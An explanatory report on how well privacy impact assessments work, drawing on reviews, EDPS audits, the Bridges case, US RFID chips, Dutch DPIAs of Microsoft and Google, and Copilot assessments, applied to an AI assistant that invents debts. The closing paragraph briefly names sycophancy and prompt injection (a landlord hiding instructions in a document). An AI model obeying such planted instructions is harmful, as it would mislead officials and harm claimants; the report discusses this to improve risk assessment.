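Claims about the quality of privacy assessments come mostly from small studies, which is why the review by Iwaya and colleagues is useful. It is a scoping review, which maps all the research on a question, including opinion pieces and accounts of personal experience, not just the strongest studies. On 1 November 2023 the researchers searched four academic databases for "privacy impact assessment" and "data protection impact assessment" and found 746 records. Two reviewers screened the records independently,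 and a third settled disagreements. They kept studies of assessments in real settings and dropped purely theoretical ones, which left 42 papers. They found three more by following citations.

The researchers then extracted every passage about the benefits or drawbacks of PIAs and sorted them into 13 positive and 17 negative themes. The most common positive theme was legal compliance and communication with regulators, followed by advice on good practice and then protection of individuals. According to some of the studies, PIAs made project teams justify the data they collect, helped developers turn legal principles into technical controls, and exposed problems while they were still cheap to fix.

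The most common complaint was about the method itself. Practitioners found PIA frameworks too complicated and risk scoring too subjective, and some studies found little evidence that PIAs achieve their aims. The second was poor execution, such as missing documentation, no clear responsibilities, and a focus on risks to the organisation over risks to its customers. The third was that organisations complete PIAs out of duty and change as little as possible. Less common complaints were that management support was lacking, that assessors depend financially on the people they assess, and that nobody checks whether promised measures were carried out.

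Iwaya and colleagues ordered the themes by how many studies discussed them, so the order does not show how often the problems occur. Seventeen of the 45 papers were first-hand accounts, some from companies such as Nokia, Siemens and Vodafone. Companies that publish articles about their PIAs are probably prouder of them than most companies are of theirs.

Thirty studies collected their own data. Of these, 28 used qualitative methods such as interviews and case studies, and four used surveys; two did both. The reviewers assessed each study against a standard checklist. According to their table, only ten of the 28 qualitative studies met the criterion for describing how they collected their data, and only five met the one for describing how they analysed it. Most of the surveys sampled whoever was convenient to ask. The exception was a survey of the EU's national data protection authorities,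 which received replies from 17 of the 27 and mostly collected the regulators' opinions. None of the surveys reported confidence intervals, the ranges that show how far a result might be off by chance.

The reviewers concluded that the research is still at an early stage and contradictory on whether PIAs work. But people in different countries and industries, using different methods, keep describing the same faults, so the faults are probably real and common. The research doesn't support an estimate of how common they are, and any percentage given for the chance that an assessor looks for the right risk is a guess.

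### What assessors look for and what they miss

The EDPS had an advantage over most researchers because it could ask institutions for their DPIAs. It received 17 finished ones, which ranged from five to 55 pages and averaged a little over 16. The EDPS considered length a weak guide to quality, but doubted that five pages were enough to assess the risks properly.

Several of the DPIAs concerned security cameras at buildings on likely routes of political demonstrations. People who know that a public body is filming them may decide not to protest, so the cameras could affect freedom of expression and assembly. Almost all of these DPIAs left out this effect. Some mentioned demonstrators, but only as a potential security risk to the institution.

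The omission is striking because the EDPS had already described the harm. Its video surveillance guidelines discussed the rights of people at demonstrations, and its DPIA guidance used a camera outside an institution's entrance as an example. If assessors can overlook a harm that their own regulator has described, they are unlikely to think unprompted of a less familiar one, such as an assistant's tendency to agree with whatever an officer suggests.

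The comparison may be too pessimistic for more tangible failures. One data protection officer told the EDPS that colleagues see data processing as "something ethereal" with no direct effect on people's lives. A letter demanding repayment of a debt the recipient doesn't owe is much easier to picture than a protester who stays at home. Assessors will probably think of invented facts sooner than they thought of freedom of assembly, but they may not think of subtler model failures.

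Studies of practitioners help to explain the narrow focus. *Challenges in assessing privacy impact* (Ferra, Wagner and colleagues, 2019) reported on focus groups held with privacy professionals in January 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect. According to Iwaya and colleagues, participants described assessments that organisations complete as standard practice and then put on a shelf. In November 2019, members of Ferra and Wagner's team put the same questions to a second set of consultants, data protection officers and academics, some of whom had taken part in the first round. *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment* (Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten, 2023) compared the two rounds.

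The GDPR had made people more aware of data protection but had not made the assessments much easier. Participants still saw organisations worry more about fines and lost customers than about harm to individuals. Participants found templates useful mainly for demonstrating compliance. They could estimate the severity of a harm reasonably well, but its likelihood was harder to estimate. One consultant called the estimate "finger in the wind", and a data protection officer called it an educated guess. Some participants wanted organisations to pool their records of data breaches so that assessors could look up how often a given accident happens.

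This matters for AI because a model's failure rate is a likelihood, and guessing it makes the whole risk score unreliable. A privacy officer could replace some of the guessing by testing a language model repeatedly, which isn't possible with a data breach. The studies give little sign that privacy professionals are used to working that way, and several participants in the second focus groups said they were not trained risk assessors.

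The focus groups were small, and participants described practice from memory. Friedewald, Schiering and colleagues (2022) gathered more direct evidence by testing a DPIA method twelve times, with start-ups, smaller firms, large companies and public bodies. Iwaya and colleagues report that the preparation alone often revealed how little the people in charge knew about the details of their own data processing. Teams overlooked risks outside normal operation, such as the police obtaining the data, and gave low priority to risks for their own employees. Hansen and colleagues add that there were difficulties between technical, legal and managerial staff, and conflicts with business interests, although the method showed promise for helping developers and decision-makers.

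Hansen and colleagues found that only 38% of organisations involve third parties in describing the process being assessed. The difficulty named most often was the complexity of the processing, at 79%, compared with 59% for lack of time. If people struggle to describe a process they run themselves, they will find it harder to describe one that a supplier runs, and harder still to describe a model that the supplier obtained from someone else.

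It would be unwise to judge a DPIA by asking the people who wrote it. The same respondents rated their DPIAs as very good (24%), good (34%) or acceptable (38%), and only one person chose "poor". The EDPS similarly found that 19 of 28 data protection officers were very satisfied with their own involvement in DPIAs, at institutions whose camera assessments had missed the effect on protesters.

Outsiders can rarely judge the quality of privacy assessments because few organisations publish them. In the survey by Hansen and colleagues, only two of 29 organisations (7%) did. Wadhwa (2012), in *Privacy impact assessment reports*, compared published reports from five countries, in what he believed was the first paper to examine the reports as well as the official guidance. He called for a central repository and for more study of whether assessors follow their own countries' methods. Two years later,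 *How Good are PIA Reports* compared British reports with the regulator's handbook and also called for a registry, after reports proved hard to find. Published reports are probably better than average, since organisations have good reason to withhold embarrassing ones.

### A court examines a DPIA

Judges occasionally examine a single assessment in detail, which researchers cannot do. In 2017 South Wales Police began trialling live facial recognition in public places, using cameras to scan the faces of passers-by and software to compare them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took the force to court. The cameras had probably scanned him in a Cardiff shopping street and at a protest. The force had written a DPIA, which the High Court found adequate in 2019.

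The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. It held that the rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the scheme breached the right to private life. The police had assumed in their DPIA that there was no such breach. They had therefore not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or the measures needed to address them, and the DPIA did not meet the requirements of the Data Protection Act 2018.

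Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same document, so quality is partly a matter of judgement even for experts. A longer document would not have fixed the fault that the Court of Appeal found. An assessor who assumes from the start that a system is lawful, or that a model is accurate, can fill in every section and still leave out the main risk.

Another part of the ruling is more directly relevant to models bought from a supplier. British public bodies have a separate duty to consider how their actions affect equality. The force's supplier would not say what data it had used to train the software, citing commercial confidentiality. The court accepted that the supplier might have good reasons for this, but held that they did not relieve the police of their own duty. It found that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software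 was not unacceptably biased by race or sex, though it did not find that the software was biased.

### What the better assessments have in common

Defenders of impact assessments can fairly argue that a badly done assessment is evidence about the people who did it and the time they had, much more than about the method. The variation in quality supports them, because it shows that the method allows good work. Under the same American statute, the State Department wrote a page and a half about radio chips in passports, while Homeland Security wrote 48 pages about similar chips for tracking foreign visitors. EU institutions working under a single regulation produced both the camera DPIAs and some that the EDPS held up as examples.

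But if assessments work only in organisations with unusual expertise and goodwill, the typical assessment will be poor, and a benefit claimant is more likely to depend on one of those. The average assessment matters to lawmakers at least as much as the best one, so it makes sense to ask which features of the good assessments other organisations could copy.

Homeland Security comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Its privacy office grew from five full-time employees in 2003 to 16, plus contractors, by 2007, and reviewed PIAs from the whole department. GAO credited the office's guidance, training and review with increasing the number and quality of PIAs. Bamberger and Mulligan also attribute the difference between the two departments to internal structure, culture, personnel and expertise, though they compare only two cases. Staff with time and authority seem to matter more than the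 wording of the law, which was the same for every agency in the table. Even so, GAO expected the office to struggle with the extra work created by its own search for systems.

The design of the form also matters. The EDPS found that screening forms with full written instructions and examples gave the best evidence that someone had considered the question, especially where the assessor had to justify each answer. A spreadsheet with yes and no columns invited the kind of response that the Covid-19 health scheme received. The EDPB's draft common template is encouraging because it prompts assessors for reasons at many points, but it can do so only on the subjects it covers, and it barely covers model behaviour.

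The better documents also start from the person affected. The EDPS praised a DPIA on using health data for publicity in a network for patients with rare diseases, because it considered how exposure might harm a patient's working life years later. It also singled out a template that asks whether the operation could make people less likely to exercise their fundamental rights. One such question on the camera forms might have been enough. An AI template could similarly ask what would happen to a claimant if the assistant stated something false and the officer believed it.

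Hiring outsiders is a less reliable remedy. Six of 39 EU institutions had used consultants for parts of a DPIA, and one complained that computer security firms saw the work as a business opportunity but lacked the data protection skills. Conversely, a privacy consultant hired for an AI assessment might know the law well but never have tested a language model. The review by Iwaya and colleagues puts more weight on independence, so that managers cannot simply overrule the assessor, and on formal approval by senior people. In a Dutch study it covers, requiring the main parties to sign off the report improved their involvement and the report's quality.

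These features tend to occur together, in organisations that already care about privacy, and no study has assigned them to some organisations and not others. Copying the form without having the staff might achieve very little. The case for a good form and an early start is stronger than for most of the other features, because both are cheap and it is easy to see how they help.

What assessors look for also depends on whom they can ask. In the survey by Hansen and colleagues, 86% of organisations request information from outside processors and 69% ask them for a list of risks and measures, but only 14% include a processor in the assessment team and 17% include a representative of the people affected. For a product built on a language model, the supplier's list may well be the only one that covers the model. A deployer that relies on that list will look for the failures the supplier chose to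 include, and a supplier that only rents the model may not know of many others.

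## Whether privacy assessments changed the design or the purchase

If a housing agency discovers that its assistant invents debts, the discovery protects people only if the agency acts on it. It is hard to tell whether organisations act on their assessments, because projects change for many reasons and managers seldom record which one was decisive. The OMB's guidance on PIAs tells American agencies to identify the choices they made as a result of the PIA, which is the record an outsider would need. In practice, the best evidence comes from a few well-documented cases. Those cases were documented partly because action followed, so they are a better guide to what makes action possible than to how often it happens.

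### Two departments and one radio chip

Bamberger and Mulligan, whose figures for 2006 showed uneven coverage, also compared how two departments assessed the same technology. A radio frequency identification (RFID) chip sends data to a nearby reader by radio, so a stranger with a reader might collect the data without touching the chip. In the mid-2000s the State Department wanted to put these chips in passports, and Homeland Security wanted them in the forms that foreign visitors carry across land borders. Both departments worked under the same law and guidance.

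The passport chip would hold a digital photograph and the information on the passport's data page. The State Department proposed the rule in February 2005 and released its privacy impact assessment (PIA) only afterwards. The PIA was a page and a half long and did not mention RFID, privacy risks, alternatives or testing. In the proposed rule, the department rejected encryption because the chip held nothing that was not already printed in the passport. This reasoning overlooked that someone might read an unprotected chip by radio while the passport was closed in a traveller's pocket. Learning only that the traveller is American could be enough to put them in danger.

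Officials discussed unauthorised reading, or "skimming", in January 2003, according to internal documents that the department later had to release under freedom of information law. The PIA still left out this risk, and the department did not order tests for it until February 2005, several months after completing the assessment.

Homeland Security planned its chips for US-VISIT, a programme that records the arrival and departure of foreign visitors. Each chip would hold only a number linked to a record in the department's database, so anyone who skimmed it would learn much less than from a chip holding personal details. The department's two privacy impact assessments (PIAs) covered the system's architecture, data flows and access controls, and listed each threat with its countermeasures. The chief privacy officer also met privacy and immigration groups, and the department took up their concerns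 in later PIAs and in the design.

Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the difference to the independence of the privacy officer at the Department of Homeland Security. Congress had created the post, and its first holder, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, reported directly to the head of the department. She prevented the department and the White House from editing her office's privacy impact assessments. She also interpreted an ambiguous clause about annual reports as a right to report straight to Congress, which gave her some leverage over reluctant colleagues. At the State Department, an assistant secretary handled privacy among many other duties, and that post was vacant for more than a year after May 2005.

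The expertise and placement of the privacy staff also mattered, in their view. Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and people who knew how government worked, and she put privacy staff inside the operating units, including US-VISIT. Staff there can question a design while engineers are still working on it.

The last explanation is outside scrutiny, but it came too late to explain the quality of the two PIAs. Kelly persuaded the department to set up an advisory committee of privacy and security experts, who met quarterly and chose their own agenda. Bamberger and Mulligan cite psychological research in which people who had to justify a decision to an audience with unknown views thought harder about possible objections. But both PIAs date from 2004, and the department announced the committee's first members in February 2005. The committee may have influenced later work on the chips.

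Two cases are too few to separate these causes, especially since all of them were present at Homeland Security and largely absent at the State Department. The outcomes also differ less than the assessments do. After public criticism, the State Department added shielding to the passport cover, a code that restricts access to authorised readers, and encryption of the transmission. The poorly assessed passport therefore got important protections, but a year late and without any proper examination of whether it needed a radio chip.

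Homeland Security abandoned its chips in February 2007. Trials at five border crossings had shown reliability problems, and GAO had pointed out that a chip in a form could not prove that the person leaving was the person who had arrived. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the PIA process contributed greatly to the scrutiny that ended the scheme. They may be right, but the scheme would probably have failed anyway because it could not meet its main purpose.

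A strong privacy office also did not guarantee good practice across the department. The data-mining tool ADVISE, for example, had not been assessed. Senator Joe Lieberman, who wrote the law requiring PIAs, complained in December 2003 that the department had failed to carry out and publish one for US-VISIT's biometric technology.

Some evidence suggests that the passport PIA was typical of the State Department. Ari Schwartz of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the Senate that most of the department's PIAs ran to one or two pages, compared with 25 to 35 at Homeland Security. In *Passport Files*, Schwartz (2008) described a consular database whose one-page PIA did not list Homeland Security among the agencies with access, although several Homeland Security units publicly said they used it. His organisation had long criticised the State Department, and Bamberger and Mulligan thank him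 for comments on their paper, so he was not a wholly independent witness. He also criticised the agencies that wrote thorough PIAs, because they too often finished them after approving the project.

Bamberger and Mulligan compare privacy impact assessments (PIAs) with environmental impact statements, which Congress has required since 1969. Many agencies resisted the statements at first. They began to take them seriously after a White House council issued detailed rules and courts started stopping projects that violated those rules. By early 2008 nobody had challenged a PIA in court. If the comparison holds, PIAs lacked somebody outside the agency who could halt a project. In the Netherlands, a body with that power did become involved.

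### How the Dutch government changed Microsoft Office

SLM Rijk, an office in the Dutch justice ministry, negotiates with Microsoft for about 300,000 government workstations. In 2018 it hired Privacy Company, a Dutch consultancy, to carry out a DPIA of the installed version of Microsoft Office. The assessors already had reason to examine telemetry, the data that software sends back to its maker about how people use it, because the Dutch data protection authority had found in October 2017 that Windows 10's handling of telemetry broke the law.

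The consultants found that Office contained a separate telemetry program. Microsoft recorded events such as a user pressing the backspace key several times in a row, according to Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise*. It also collected the sentences before and after a word that someone looked up in the online spelling checker. Customers could not switch the collection off, and they could not read the data because Microsoft encoded it. Microsoft disclosed that there were between 23,000 and 25,000 types of event and that 20 to 30 engineering teams worked with them. The customer could find the hidden flow of data but needed Microsoft's help to understand it. The DPIA listed eight high risks.

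*DPIA Windows 10 Enterprise v.1809 and preview v. 1903* (Nas and Terra, 2019) shows the technical method most clearly. A government IT supplier built a test laboratory and wrote four scenarios that imitated an ordinary official's work. It recorded the data leaving the computer during the scenarios and for three days afterwards. The scenarios were detailed enough that a laboratory could repeat them on a later version of Windows and compare the results.

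Microsoft agreed to an improvement plan on 26 October 2018, about two weeks before the ministry published the DPIA. The agreement therefore came before any bad press about the DPIA, though Microsoft may well have expected some. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security (2018) told parliament that Microsoft had promised to deliver changed software for checking by April 2019. Until then, government organisations were to use temporary settings to block the data flows. If the changes proved inadequate, the ministry could take the matter to the regulator.

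The changed version arrived on time and included a choice of telemetry levels and a tool for viewing the data. The government tested it and was satisfied. In May the two sides also agreed new contract terms that let Microsoft use the data for three purposes instead of eight. The terms prohibited profiling and advertising unless the customer asked for them, and provided for yearly audits. According to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security (2019), the product changes reached Microsoft's enterprise customers worldwide, but the contract terms at first covered only the central government. That November, Microsoft announced in *Introducing more privacy transparency for our commercial cloud customers* (2019) that it would offer the new terms to all its commercial customers.

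The evidence that the assessment led to changes is much stronger in the Dutch case than in the American ones. The changes match the DPIA's findings, the government checked them, and Microsoft (2019) credited its discussions with the Dutch ministry and other customers. Microsoft had an interest in appearing responsive, but suppliers seldom name the customer whose questions led them to change a product.

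Testing the product again uncovered data collection that a customer would not have found by reading the documentation alone. Microsoft had explained that at the lowest telemetry setting, the installed software would send no diagnostic data about its use. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019) reports that the consultants saw little difference between that setting and the next one up. Microsoft then replied that it always collected two further kinds of data, about online features and about essential services such as licence checks.

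The web and mobile versions of Office still lacked the improvements, and at least three of the iPhone and iPad apps sent usage data to an American company that specialised in predicting people's behaviour for marketing. The government advised its organisations to avoid those versions for the time being. The consultants counted five high risks in those versions and concluded that only Microsoft could effectively reduce them. Privacy Company's later *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* still found six high risks, and Microsoft again promised measures.

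### Google and the regulator's deadline

The same consultants examined Google's office software, now called Google Workspace, between December 2019 and June 2020 and found ten high risks. The main dispute was over diagnostic data about how each employee used the services. Google claimed the right to use these data for its own purposes, and later published a list of 17 that it could change at any time. The first negotiations removed only two of the ten risks, so the ministry consulted the data protection authority under Article 36 of the GDPR on 15 February 2021, according to Privacy Company's *Dutch Government Consults Data Protection Authority on Privacy Risks of Google Workspace* (2021).

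The organisations that buy technology for Dutch schools and universities also asked the regulator for advice. On 31 May the regulator told the education ministers that schools should stop using Workspace before the new school year if Google could not solve the problems. DutchNews.nl's *Privacy watchdog recommends schools, ministries ditch Google* (2021) reports that *Het Financieele Dagblad*, which obtained the confidential advice, considered the regulator's criticism of Google unusually strong. Google risked losing many schools, since 52% of primary schools and 36% of secondary schools used Workspace.

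By August, within six months of the request to the regulator, Google had agreed to measures against the remaining eight high risks. According to Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021), Google accepted three purposes for most of the data in its core services and kept a fixed list of others for itself, such as billing and detecting abuse. The first round of talks had dealt with only two of the ten high risks. This suggests that outside pressure mattered a great deal, although the talks continued throughout and Google might have conceded more anyway.

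Google then had to carry out its promises. The regulator intervened again in 2023, writing in *Borging privacy in het onderwijs bij Google producten* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023) that it expected the ministers to end the use of Google's products before the next school year if that use turned out to be unlawful. In June the consultants concluded that Google had dealt with the high risks they had checked, and in July the education ministry told parliament that Google had kept its commitments, according to Venables (2023), a Google security executive. Two remaining risks, about sending data abroad, took longer to resolve. In *Updated verification report Google Workspace Enterprise*, Nas and Terra (2024) judged that all nine high risks on the updated list had gone or become low.

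The June 2023 verdict came three and a half years after the first assessment began. A supplier could replace a language model several times in that period, leaving the customer to check repairs to a model it no longer used.

During the checks, Google added Smart Compose to Workspace, a machine-learning feature that suggests text as people type. Nas and Terra (2024), in *New findings verification review Google Workspace Enterprise*, could not tell at first whether the negotiated terms covered it, and they objected that Google was steering users towards switching it on. Google confirmed that the terms did cover it, and the consultants concluded that officials could use the feature without additional data protection risks. The consultants were skilled and had a laboratory, but they had been hired to write a privacy assessment, so they examined who could use the data and how Google obtained consent.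 Checking whether the suggested sentences were true was outside the scope of their review.

The Dutch office has continued to work this way. In July 2026 it cleared Google Cloud for use by central government, provided organisations apply the recommended measures (Tarre, 2026, *Dutch review clears Google Cloud for public sector use*). It has also assessed Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

### Why it worked, and how much would carry over

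These are the strongest cases of a customer finding a problem that only the software's maker could fix, and getting it fixed. But the Dutch government had several advantages that a housing agency buying an AI assistant would mostly lack.

A laboratory does not need the supplier's permission to record the data leaving a computer, and one recording is enough to show that the software sends a particular item. If an AI assistant invents a debt once, that shows it can make the mistake, but the agency using it would still need to know how often it does.

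Microsoft and Google could also promise a remedy and deliver it, because a company can agree not to use data for advertising or add a switch that turns off telemetry. An upstream developer may be able to make invented debts rarer, but it cannot honestly guarantee that a language model will never produce one. The customer would have to agree on an acceptable failure rate and then measure the actual rate after every update.

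The law strengthened the government's position. If a company collects personal data without a legal basis, the regulator can order it to stop, and the Dutch regulator was evidently willing to act. Data protection rules are much less definite about how many false summaries an office assistant may produce. An agency that complained about one error in 500 summaries might struggle to name the rule its supplier had broken.

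The government's bargaining power also helped. It negotiated as a single customer and was considering Workspace as an alternative to Microsoft's products, so Google had new business to win. A single municipality has nothing comparable to offer. Privacy Company advised other organisations to negotiate through an umbrella body or professional association, and Dutch schools and universities did so through their purchasing cooperatives. Because the assessments were published, smaller organisations could start from a technical investigation they could not have paid for, but they still had to examine their own use of the software. For example, the original assessment of Google's education software covered two universities, and the regulator pointed out that it had not considered children.

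Finally, the Dutch negotiators dealt with the companies that wrote the software, but the housing agency's supplier may rent its model from an upstream developer that has no contract with the agency. The supplier can pass on the complaint, add a filter or switch to another model, but it cannot promise that the developer will fix the model.

### What a deployer can do with a finding

If the agency finds that its assistant invents a debt in 2% of summaries, it can respond in five main ways, most of which the Dutch government also used or considered.

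| Response | Example | Effect on the invented debts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or stop using the product | The regulator's advice to Dutch schools | Ends them at this agency | Expensive once staff depend on the product |
| Restrict its use | Dutch advice to avoid the web and mobile versions of Office | Keeps them out of the most sensitive cases | Staff may ignore the restriction |
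| Change the settings | Lowest telemetry level in Windows | Reduces them only if the settings affect accuracy | The agency can change only what the supplier lets it change |
| Add human review | An officer checks each summary against the file | Catches some of them | Checking takes time, and attention fades |
| Press the supplier | Negotiations with Microsoft and Google | May lead to a repair for every customer | Requires bargaining power and patience |

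Refusing to use a product is the surest protection and probably the least common. If the Dutch schools had followed the regulator's advice, their administrators would have had to replace the software over the summer holiday, after an exhausting year of online teaching. An agency that assesses the assistant before signing the contract can refuse it with far less disruption. Late assessments therefore make it harder to act on problems as well as to detect them.

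Settings were very effective against telemetry because someone could shut off the flow of data. They also required action from every customer. Google's concessions fully protected a school only if it accepted the new contract terms and carried out a long list of technical measures, such as blocking YouTube and other services outside the agreement. With a language model, the agency might be able to change the instructions or limit which files the assistant searches. That could reduce the errors, but the agency would have to test the new configuration to find out.

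Human review is the easiest measure to write into an assessment. If officers catch 70% of the invented debts, the share that gets through is:

0.02 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.006

If officers catch 70% of the errors, six in every thousand summaries would still contain one, down from 20. The 70% is an assumption, and an agency that used it in its DPIA without testing its officers would still be relying on a guess. The agency could plant known errors in a sample of summaries and count how many the officers notice. The test should take place under normal workloads, since people usually check more carefully when they know someone is watching.

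The agency can combine these responses, for example by restricting the assistant to routine letters and requiring checks on every sum of money while it presses the supplier for a better version. The Dutch government similarly blocked data flows during its negotiations. All of these measures limit the damage at one agency or put pressure on someone else, because only the upstream developer can retrain the model.

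Amsterdam had much more control when it developed Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation of possible errors or fraud. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review and the non-profit investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes the project. The model used 15 characteristics of each applicant and deliberately left out nationality, gender and age. Tests of an early version showed that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The city reduced this bias by reweighting the training data, which a customer cannot do.

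Amsterdam then tried the revised model on real applications in 2023. The bias returned, this time against Dutch nationals and women, and the model did no better than the city's caseworkers. The city abandoned the project after spending about half a million euros.

Amsterdam had access to the data, the model and the people who built it, and its fix still failed in practice. So when a supplier says it has fixed a model, the customer has good reason to test the new version on its own cases. Amsterdam also compared the model with the caseworkers who already did the job, and saw that it would lose little by dropping the model. A deployer that buys a model can make the same comparison, provided it does so before the old process is gone.

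## What deployers' assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot and My AI found

Amsterdam built the model it tested, but most public bodies that assess a language-model product are buying it, and many are buying the same one. Microsoft 365 Copilot summarises documents, drafts text and answers questions inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. It uses a service called Microsoft Graph to find material in the customer's files and emails, and a language model writes the answer. The housing agency's assistant would work in much the same way. Assessments of Copilot from the Netherlands, Denmark, Britain and New Zealand are public, so we can compare how different assessors judged the same product.

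### The Dutch assessment

SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, has more than 120 member institutions. It assessed Copilot with the justice ministry's vendor office and Privacy Company, a consultancy that had earlier examined Microsoft Office and Google Workspace. SURF's team for such assessments had ten employees, compared with Microsoft's 221,000, according to *Balancing big tech demands, community & values* (Meulenkamp and Kappetijn, 2025).

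The first report came out in December 2024. According to Computable, it ran to 213 pages and described four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo to government IT managers, attributes the high risks mainly to Microsoft's lack of openness about how it handles personal data. The vendor office advised that organisations could not yet use Copilot lawfully. Existing pilots could continue if they stayed small, had enough supervision and did not aim to process personal data.

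Three of the four high risks concerned data about the people using Copilot. Users could not get a full and intelligible copy of that data, Microsoft did not document exactly what it collected, and it might keep the data long enough for someone to identify the people it described. The fourth risk was that Copilot might generate false or incomplete statements about a person, which could harm them socially or financially.

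IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, summarised the reasoning behind that last risk. Microsoft puts a warning under every answer, but the assessors thought users would still miss too many errors, because the chat format encourages people to trust the text and Microsoft did too little to counter that trust. Microsoft also claimed that the answers were getting more reliable but didn't show customers the results of its measurements, so they had to estimate the likelihood of a false answer without that evidence.

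PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes how the assessors tested Copilot for the 217-page update of September 2025. They intercepted network traffic while using Copilot on Windows, on macOS and in a browser, and found 208 types of telemetry event. They also asked Copilot questions, and some of the answers contained invented academic papers and wrong attributions.

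In response to a question about international data transfers, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but cited the same article as the source for all of them. That article was one of ten stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's document system. Because there were only ten, the assessors could check the answer against all of them. An official with thousands of files and a deadline might well have accepted the list, since each paper appeared to have a source.

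The test doesn't show how much of the error came from the model. A language model can easily invent five plausible titles, but Copilot's search may have supplied only one article, or the software that attaches references may have attached the wrong one. To tell these causes apart, a customer would need a log of what the model received and direct access to the same model.

Microsoft's filters make this harder still. Copilot has a filter for harmful content and a newer one for "workplace harms", which is meant to stop it from evaluating employees based on their messages. When the assessors updated their assessment, customers could not switch off or adjust either filter, and Microsoft had published four sentences about the newer one's purpose. If Copilot summarised a message that included a complaint about a manager and left out the complaint, the customer could hardly tell whether the model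 had missed it or a filter had removed it.

### What happened to the four high risks

| High risk in December 2024 | What Microsoft did or promised | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot get a full copy of data about their use | Explained the empty fields in its replies and promised better access | Low |
| Microsoft does not document what it collects | Promised fuller documentation | Low |
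| Microsoft keeps the data long enough to identify people | Set a limit of 18 months | Medium |
| Copilot generates false or incomplete personal data | Promised changes to the screen that would encourage checking | Medium |

Microsoft's promises on data were more definite from the start. In a December 2024 letter, it promised to give the vendor office more detailed categories of the data it processed, with their purposes and usual retention times, by 4 April 2025. It also set the 18-month limit on retention. Its previous terms had let it keep the data for as long as someone remained a user, plus 180 days. The IBD noted that this could exceed ten years for a long-serving official.

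On accuracy, the letter committed Microsoft to "discuss" an approach to an industry-wide standard and to "investigate options" for helping customers evaluate the output themselves. Microsoft could do both without making the output more accurate.

Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reports two medium and nine low risks. SURF stopped advising against Copilot and recommended restraint. It warned that the medium risks could become high again if Microsoft did too little, and that the other nine were low only for institutions that took the recommended measures.

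Privacy Company attributed the better accuracy rating to measures that Microsoft had taken or announced, some of which the assessors could not yet verify. A screen that prompts users to check Copilot's answers may make them less likely to believe an invented paper, which would reduce the risk. But nobody had published a failure rate for either date, so readers of the two reports cannot tell whether the model had begun to invent fewer papers.

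The assessors reviewed Copilot again in May 2026 and kept the accuracy and retention risks at medium. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) reports Microsoft's view that Copilot meets the GDPR's accuracy principle because it supports users and does not decide for them, so they should review what it writes. That argument depends on how well users review the output, and seventeen months earlier the assessors had rated the risk as high because they expected users to miss errors.

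The risk rating for data retention also stayed at medium, so the data findings were not a complete success. Microsoft kept the data for 18 months, the assessors thought that was too long, and a shorter limit would settle the disagreement. For the accuracy finding, however, neither side had stated what error rate would be good enough.

Privacy measures can make accuracy worse. The assessors recommended blocking Copilot's access to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, because Microsoft could use data sent there for its own commercial purposes. IBD warned municipalities that blocking Bing would make the answers less accurate, since Copilot would rely on older information. An agency that tests Copilot with Bing on and then turns Bing off for privacy reasons has not tested the configuration its staff will use.

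The vendor office also began a broader assessment, covering fundamental rights other than privacy. The AI Act did not require one for Copilot, but the office wanted experience with the method. It stopped before finishing because the method suited a general-purpose system poorly, and SLM Rijk said it would look for additional methods and official guidance. Copilot might summarise both a budget and a disciplinary file, so an assessor has no single decision to examine, unlike with a hiring tool, which has one purpose and affects a known group of people.

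Some institutions were using Copilot well before the first report. Cursor's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s Copilot* quotes an employee of Eindhoven University of Technology who said the university began a pilot with fifty staff in May 2024, alongside twenty other institutions. A pilot lets assessors examine a working product, but fifty users will mostly encounter the more common failures.

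Waiting to adopt Copilot also has drawbacks. *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026) reports that the University of Twente planned to start a pilot for 250 employees in September 2026, and that its chief information security officer said many staff already used AI that the university did not provide. Refusing Copilot may not protect anyone if staff paste files into a free chatbot instead.

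### The Danish assessment

*Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), by Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, is the longest of the Copilot assessments, at 245 pages. Økonomistyrelsen is a Danish government agency responsible for state purchasing, and Statens It runs computer systems for about 42,000 government users. They wrote the DPIA for other authorities to use as a starting point, and published the second version in February 2026.

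The DPIA covers three uses of Copilot by officials: internal work such as summarising reports, asking questions in an internal support chat, and getting help with citizens' cases, including drafting letters and decisions. The third is very close to the use the housing agency is considering. The DPIA excludes fully automated decisions, profiling and any service in which citizens talk to Copilot themselves.

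The two agencies identified 11 risks. Two are mainly failures of the model: factually wrong answers and hallucinations that lead to wrong decisions or guidance, and bias that leads to unjustified differences in treatment. Six concern the authority's own conduct, such as unclear responsibilities, staff who do not understand the tool, and reviewers who trust it too much. The other three concern Microsoft's use of data, data transfers through web search, and changes to terms or functions that harm people's rights.

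This list is better than one an assessor would draw up from the EDPB's illustrations of malfunctions. It includes invented facts and also the weakness of the usual remedy, human review, since an official who over-trusts Copilot will not catch them. But it has no separate entries for sycophancy or prompt injection, so an authority that used it as a checklist could easily overlook the officer who asks a leading question or the landlord who hides instructions in a document.

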